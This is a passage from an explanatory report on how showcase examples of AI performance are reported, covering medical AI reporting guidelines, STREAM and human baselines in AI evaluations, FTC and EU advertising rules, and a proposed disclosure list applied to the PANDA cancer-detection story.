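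There is less evidence on the other guidelines. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked studies in kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that authors often left out how they had prompted the model. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covered eight studies, none of which published its full prompts, and only one cited a guideline for language models. Huo and colleagues report that fewer than 40% of 137 early studies of chatbot advice gave key details such as the date of the questions or the number of chats. Those studies came before CHART, so they show a need for it but don't test whether it works.

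STARD-AI is too new for anyone to have measured compliance well. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage authors. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, which may not be typical, the authors gave a location in their paper for most items but left nine rows blank, including those on sample size, error analysis, funding and commercial interests. Partial compliance is common with older checklists. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reviewed 91 studies of AI for brain scans, and none fully met the guidelines it applied.

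### Human scores in AI companies' reports

AI companies often publish a report on the tests they ran before releasing a model. No journal reviews these reports, but researchers have proposed standards for them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a company that compares its model with people should report how many took part, their qualifications, and how it recruited and motivated them. It should also report how long they had, what tools they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's.

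These details can change what a comparison means. "Above the human average" could mean above the average for virology professors or for students who answered quickly for a small payment. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a poorly run human test produces a low score, which makes the model look better. That would exaggerate the danger in a safety report and the product's quality in an advertisement.

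*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write STREAM. Seven of the 23 criteria were not met even partially by any report. The companies had published the reports before STREAM existed, so they hadn't ignored it.

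Google DeepMind's report gave no human scores for its chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues added scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The omission had therefore hidden the model's strong results, whereas a showcase example would highlight them. One of the added comparisons was flawed because the experts had answered a harder version of the test than the model.

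In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, the human scores that researchers compare with those of AI models. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims that models outperform people. Their checklist covers how researchers design the human test, recruit participants, run the test, analyze the results and publish them. McCaslin and colleagues draw on the review to warn, among other things, that many baselines use too few people and that researchers sometimes shorten the human test to save money.

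*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 101 reports that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score. Another 28 gave a score but not how many people it was based on, and only one stated a time limit.

The team then gave people 960 questions from ten of these tests. When participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the first condition, but only 6 beat people in the second. A headline could accurately report that most of the models outperform humans or that most don't, depending on which condition it used.

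People can do better than even the higher human score. Participants couldn't zoom in, and most of the questions that people missed and strong models got right involved detailed images or street scenes.

Kang and colleagues also counted disagreements between models and people in both directions. Every one of the 20 models correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people with unlimited time got wrong. Fourteen of the models did worse than people overall, but a company selling even the weakest could fill a web page with examples of it beating humans. One of the models missed 353 questions that most people got right.

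### Testimonials in advertising

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising. Its latest advice on customers' stories is in *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). If a customer describes a result that depends on a key feature of the product, people will probably take it as what customers generally get, so the advertiser needs evidence that the result is typical. Without that evidence, the advertisement should clearly state what customers can generally expect, and the advertiser needs evidence for that too. The story itself can't be the evidence, since Section 255.2, which LegalFix's *Consumer endorsements* reproduces, states that such endorsements "are not competent and reliable scientific evidence".

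Suppose a chatbot company runs an advertisement in which a patient says the chatbot identified a disease her doctors had missed. If most users in her position don't get the right answer, the company should say how many do, for example "one in five". Few companies have the follow-up data to support such a figure.

Advertisers used to be allowed either to state the generally expected result or to disclose that a customer's experience had limited relevance to other people (Federal Register, 2008). Many chose the second option and printed "results not typical". The FTC tested such disclaimers on consumers and found that many still expected similar results. It removed the second option in 2009, which the American Bar Association's *Advertising Claim Substantiation Handbook* (2017) describes as the end of a safe harbour. In one of the FTC's examples, a woman says she lost 50 pounds in six months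 with a diet product. The advertisement should add something like "most women who use it for six months lose at least 15 pounds".

The rule on typical results is the existing rule that best fits showcase examples, because it requires a number where advertisers would prefer a vague warning. But it doesn't specifically mention false alarms, so an advertiser could state how often its AI finds a disease and leave out how often it raises a false alarm, though that might still count as deceptive. The rule also comes from FTC guides, which the agency describes as interpretations of the law that give businesses a basis for voluntary compliance. Because the guides aren't laws themselves, the FTC can act against a company only by showing that an advertisement broke the general ban on deceptive practices.

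The FTC has applied that general ban to claims about AI. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for software that detects AI-written text. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Both cases concerned broad claims about performance, and neither depended on the rule about typical results. A company that published one true story and made no general claim would be harder to challenge.

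Another FTC rule, from 2024, deals with selection more directly. It bars companies from presenting the customer reviews on their websites as all or most of those they received if they have hidden the negative ones. But companies don't usually present a page of success stories as a complete set of reviews.

In the European Union, Article 7 of the Medical Device Regulation bans advertising that may mislead patients or users about what a device does, how safe it is or how well it performs. The ban covers failing to tell them about a likely risk of using the device as intended, which arguably includes unnecessary biopsies after false alarms. But the article doesn't require advertisers to state typical results, and it applies only to products with a medical purpose. It probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for diagnosis, even if people use it for that.

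### News stories, blogs and executives' posts

The FTC's guides don't apply to a newspaper article about a patient's diagnosis, because the newspaper isn't advertising the chatbot. They also don't apply to patients who post about their own experience and have no connection to the company. If the company quotes the article or a patient's post in an advertisement, the quotation becomes an endorsement and the guides apply. The company can still benefit from many news articles about an exceptional case without having to state the typical result.

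A doctor who praises an AI system in its maker's advertisement should disclose a fee, and if the advertisement presents her as an expert, her opinion should rest on a proper evaluation of the product. The guides impose no such duty on a doctor interviewed by a journalist, although the journalist may ask about money, as one did when László Tabár discussed Kheiron's software.

Advertising rules apply less clearly to executives' posts. When Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, he was describing his own company's product. The rule on typical results wouldn't apply, because it covers customers' experiences. The general ban on deception could apply to a post that promotes a product, but a regulator would have to show that the post was likely to mislead customers about something that affected their decisions. Few people would choose a chatbot for its work on an Erdős problem.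 Public criticism got Weil's post removed faster than any regulator could have.

Company research blogs may not be covered by either reporting guidelines or advertising rules. If a blog post accompanies a paper, the guidelines cover the paper but not the post. Many posts have no paper, and mathematics and software have no widely used equivalent of CONSORT-AI. A regulator might treat a post as advertising if it promoted something for sale, but an unreleased system is not yet for sale.

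### A disclosure list

The existing rules cover most of the information that a reader needs, but no single rule covers all of it. A short list could apply to any showcase example, wherever it appears:

- **Selection rule:** who chose this case, from which cases, and why.
- **Number tried:** all the cases or attempts, including those at other sites or with earlier versions.
- **All outcomes:** how often only the AI succeeded, only the human did, both did or neither did.
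- **False alarms:** the number for the AI and the number for the people.
- **Comparator:** who the people were, how many took part, and what time, tools and information they had.
- **Reference standard:** what settled the answer, and whether anyone checked the cases that nobody flagged.
- **Version:** which model, with which settings or alert threshold, and when.
- **Funding:** who paid for the test and the publicity.

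"Unknown" should be an acceptable answer because it is much more informative than no answer. For a mathematical proof, the reference standard might be a check in Lean and a search for earlier solutions. The false alarms would be the wrong proofs that people had to read.

The table applies the list to the *New York Times* story about Qiu Sijun, the retired bricklayer whose pancreatic cancer PANDA detected.

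| Item | Disclosed? | What readers learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rule | No | One of about 24 patients, chosen for unstated reasons |
| Number tried | Yes | More than 180,000 scans |
| All outcomes | Partly | Cancers found with PANDA's help, but not those it missed or those only doctors caught |
| False alarms | Partly | About 1,400 alerts and 300 follow-ups, but no figure for doctors |
| Comparator | Partly | Doctors reading scans ordered for other reasons, some of whose patients had symptoms |
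| Reference standard | Partly | Surgery for Mr Qiu, but no follow-up of people without alerts |
| Version | Unclear | The developers changed the system during their earlier research |
| Funding | Partly | Alibaba developed PANDA, but who paid for its use is unclear |

The article is better than most showcase examples because it gives a denominator. Its most important omission is the number of cancers PANDA missed among the other scans. Readers can't tell whether it missed 5, which would make it a very good detector, or 100, which would make it a poor one.

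### Objections

Counting the cancers that PANDA missed would take years of follow-up, and nobody should have to wait for that before telling a true story. But the software already records how many scans it has read and how many alerts it has raised, so those figures are easy to report. They could fit in a short caption: "One of about 24 cancers found after 1,400 alerts on 180,000 scans; missed cancers not yet counted." Patients who describe their own illness can't know most of these figures and shouldn't be expected to supply them. The duty should fall on companies, hospitals and researchers, who can find out, and on journalists, who can ask them.

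Companies may also want to keep some information secret. For details that could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them. The same method could work for trade secrets. But the number of attempts or false alarms reveals very little about how a system works, and companies mostly withhold it because it might look bad. A company that publishes its failures while its rivals stay silent may lose customers. A rule requiring every company to disclose would address that problem, so it is a weak argument against disclosure.

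The list applies to anyone who makes a claim, including a hospital that boasts about its surgeons or a critic who describes a cancer that an AI missed. Supporters of AI can fairly object that nobody demands these figures from doctors. Hospitals also advertise with patients' stories, and few patients know how many cancers their own radiologist misses. The human figures will sometimes help the AI's case. In Google's NHS study, for example, the AI's sensitivity looks poor until it is compared with the first reader's.

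A hospital would be applying a double standard if it refused to use an AI system until it had complete figures but kept using an older procedure that had none. A missing figure is a reason to give a story less weight, but it doesn't show that patients would be better off without the system.

The most serious risk is that people will fill in the list without telling readers anything useful. Vasey and colleagues warn that following DECIDE-AI doesn't show that a study is good, and authors can satisfy some of its items by saying that they didn't do the work. Trials could also score well on CONSORT-AI without identifying which version of the AI they tested. A list that requires numbers is harder to satisfy with empty phrases, but a company could still meet it by choosing a weak comparator and describing it accurately.

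A company can also put the numbers where few people will look. The FTC requires important disclosures to be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. A company that told a patient's story in a video and reported the false alarms only on a linked page would not meet that standard.
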